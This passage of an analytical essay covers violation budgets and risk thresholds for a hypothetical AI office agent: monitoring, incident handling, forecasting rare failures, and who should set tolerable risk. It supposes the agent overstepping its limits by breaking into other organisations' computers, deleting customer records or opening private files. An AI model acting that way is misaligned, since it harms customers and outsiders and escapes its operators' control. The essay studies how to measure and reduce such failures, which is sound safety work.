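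Suppose it sets a target of 1 in 1 million sessions for severe violations, such as breaking into another organisation's computers or deleting a customer's records without permission. At 2 million sessions a month, this target allows two such events a month. The burn-rate alert is useless for events this rare, because a burn rate of 14.4 corresponds to only 0.04 events an hour. A single event in an hour is a rate of 1 in 2,778 sessions, or 360 times the target.

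Every suspected severe violation therefore needs incident handling, whatever the monthly total. Staff should stop the agent, preserve its logs, contact anyone it harmed and check whether the law requires a report. The workload is manageable even if most alerts are false. If the severe-violation monitor wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 sessions, it produces 20 false alerts a month, which take 20 hours to handle at an hour each.

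The company can still use the target to judge over a longer period whether its safeguards are good enough. By the rule of three, it needs about 3 million sessions without an event, or six weeks of use, to confirm that the agent meets the target. If monitoring detects 80% of events, it needs 3.75 million sessions, or about eight weeks.

Even this assumes that the agent stays the same. deVadoss ties each claim about a failure rate to one fixed combination of model, prompts, tools and memory, so any change requires new evidence. Under that rule, a company that updated its agent every month would never collect enough sessions to confirm the target. Reusing evidence from earlier versions may be sensible after a small change to a prompt but is risky after a change of model.

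An agent that meets the target can also fail the test by bad luck. An agent whose severe-violation rate is half the target has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million sessions without an event, and an agent at a tenth of the target has a 74% chance. One event in six weeks therefore doesn't prove that the agent misses the target, but it does require an investigation.

### Forecasting severe violations before release

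The company wants to learn about severe violations before its customers report them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict rare failures from much smaller tests. A test normally records only whether a model failed on each prompt, but a model can pass 1,000 prompts and still have a small chance of failing on some of them. So they also measured the probability of failure on each prompt, meaning the share of answers that would fail if the model answered it many times.

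The forecast then extrapolates from the worst prompts. Write the failure probability as 10⁻ᵃ. Under the scaling law that Jones and colleagues use, *a* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In a made-up example, the worst prompt in a typical 100 has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 (*a* = 4), and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 1,000 (*a* = 3). The factor is 0.75, so the forecasts are as follows:

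| Number of prompts | *a* | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 1 in 18 |

The 1,000-prompt test would probably have recorded no failures, but the forecast suggests that some prompt among a million would be fairly dangerous. (Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten worst prompts, not to two points as here.)

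In their tests of dangerous chemical and biological requests, forecasts extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but a factor of ten is the difference between 2 severe violations a month and 20. The company could therefore use a forecast as a reason to delay a release, but not to show that the agent meets its target.

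The method also takes much more computation for agents. Jones and colleagues could often read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, but an agent's session may involve hundreds of steps, and measuring a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure would take tens of thousands of repeats of each task. Their longest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in scale, and they did not test what happens when users' requests change. The method is most useful for finding tasks with an unexpectedly high failure probability, so that the company can fix those failures before release.

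### Where a figure of 0.1% comes from

The arithmetic doesn't justify choosing a budget of 0.1%, even though the figure sounds strict. *SLOs for Non-Deterministic Systems*, a practical guide for engineers from tianpan.co, recommends the same figure for safety violations, along with budgets of 5% for factual errors, 1% for badly formatted output and 10% for irrelevant answers. It advises teams to measure their current performance before setting targets, which helps avoid unrealistic ones, but it doesn't explain why 0.1% is an acceptable rate of unsafe responses.

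The categories are also too broad. The guide calls an invented legal citation catastrophic, yet such a citation would presumably count the same as a wrong date under the 5% budget for factual errors. An assistant that gave 2 million answers a month could make 100,000 errors of either kind without exceeding that budget.

A company can justify a rate by estimating the harm it would allow. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected harm from misuse of AI by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. The office agent's company could do something similar. If 1 in 2,000 minor scope violations exposes confidential information to the wrong person, a monthly budget of 2,000 violations allows about one exposure. If an exposure costs the people affected $20,000 on average, the budget allows about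 $20,000 of harm a month. The company can then compare this with the cost of halving the violation rate.

The least reliable figure is the 1 in 2,000, which depends on how often minor violations lead to major harm. The company could estimate it by tracing what happened after a few thousand violations, but would find only one or two exposures. Anterola and colleagues face a worse version of this problem. They describe their cybersecurity inputs as illustrative assumptions, and for biological weapons they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a number.

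Copying a figure from another industry isn't much safer. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits from other industries or countries. The results are inconsistent, with the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

### Who may set the rate

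Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable, because companies profit from taking risks that partly fall on other people. Companies should set limits themselves only if regulators don't. Many experts seem to agree. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds for intolerable risks.

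In practice, developers decide how much risk to tolerate, often without stating a level. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out that they set it implicitly through the safeguards they choose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's process for choosing its risk tolerance at 0% because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what they would accept.

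Involving a regulator in every budget would be excessive. If the agent opens a stray folder on a customer's own computer, the customer bears most of the risk and can negotiate a limit in the contract, provided the company discloses the measured rate. But someone whose website the agent attacks hasn't agreed to any limit, so the company shouldn't decide what rate is tolerable for violations that mainly harm outsiders.

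Koessler and colleagues advise against making the limit the sole basis for a decision while risk estimates remain so unreliable, whoever sets it. They also warn that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. The office agent's scheme is vulnerable to this, since raising the assumed *f* from 0.05% to 0.08% would halve the reported violations without changing the agent. An outside auditor should therefore check *s* and *f* as well as the final rate.

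Even so, a company that has committed to 2,000 violations can't easily decide, after counting 2,600, that 3,000 would have been fine.

### The objection that a budget licenses harm

Many people will find it wrong to plan for 2,000 violations a month, because each one affects somebody. A customer whose private files the agent opened is not helped by the 1,998,000 sessions without a violation. A budget may also change how staff behave. Google's engineers treat an unused error budget as room to take risks with new releases. A manager with 500 violations left in the budget on the 25th of the month might likewise approve a careless update.

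An agent that sometimes fails will do so whether or not the company sets a budget for violations. Koessler and colleagues note that companies already make these trade-offs implicitly when they decide to release a model. Writing down a number lets customers and regulators object to it. A company that claims to tolerate no violations may also be tempted not to look for them.

Switching the agent off also has costs. In one of deVadoss's simulations, an agent's failure rate jumps from 2% to 20%, and a monitor then hands its work to a fallback, such as human staff. This cuts failures from about 220 to 41. But if each task the fallback handles costs a fifth as much as a failure, the total cost rises slightly, from 220 to 229 units. A regulator who looked only at failures would miss this increase. The result depends on the relative costs, though, and a failure in which the agent breaks into a hospital's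 network costs far more than five tasks done by hand.

The objection is right that an unused allowance for violations should not be treated as permission for more of them. Safety regulators use a better model, the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". UK nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million. Between those levels, the principle requires operators to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics call this vague, with some reason, but it means that being under the limit is not enough to make a risk acceptable.

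The office agent's company could set an upper limit of 0.1% and a lower limit of 0.01% on the agent's violation rate. When the rate is between the two, engineers would have to fix any cause of violations unless the cost is clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The company should also lower the upper limit as the agent improves, and correct the harm from each violation it finds, even in months when the agent is well within budget.

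The word "budget" is misleading for severe violations. The target of 1 in 1 million describes how reliable the safeguards should be. It does not allow the company two break-ins a month, and the company would owe the second victim the same response as the first.
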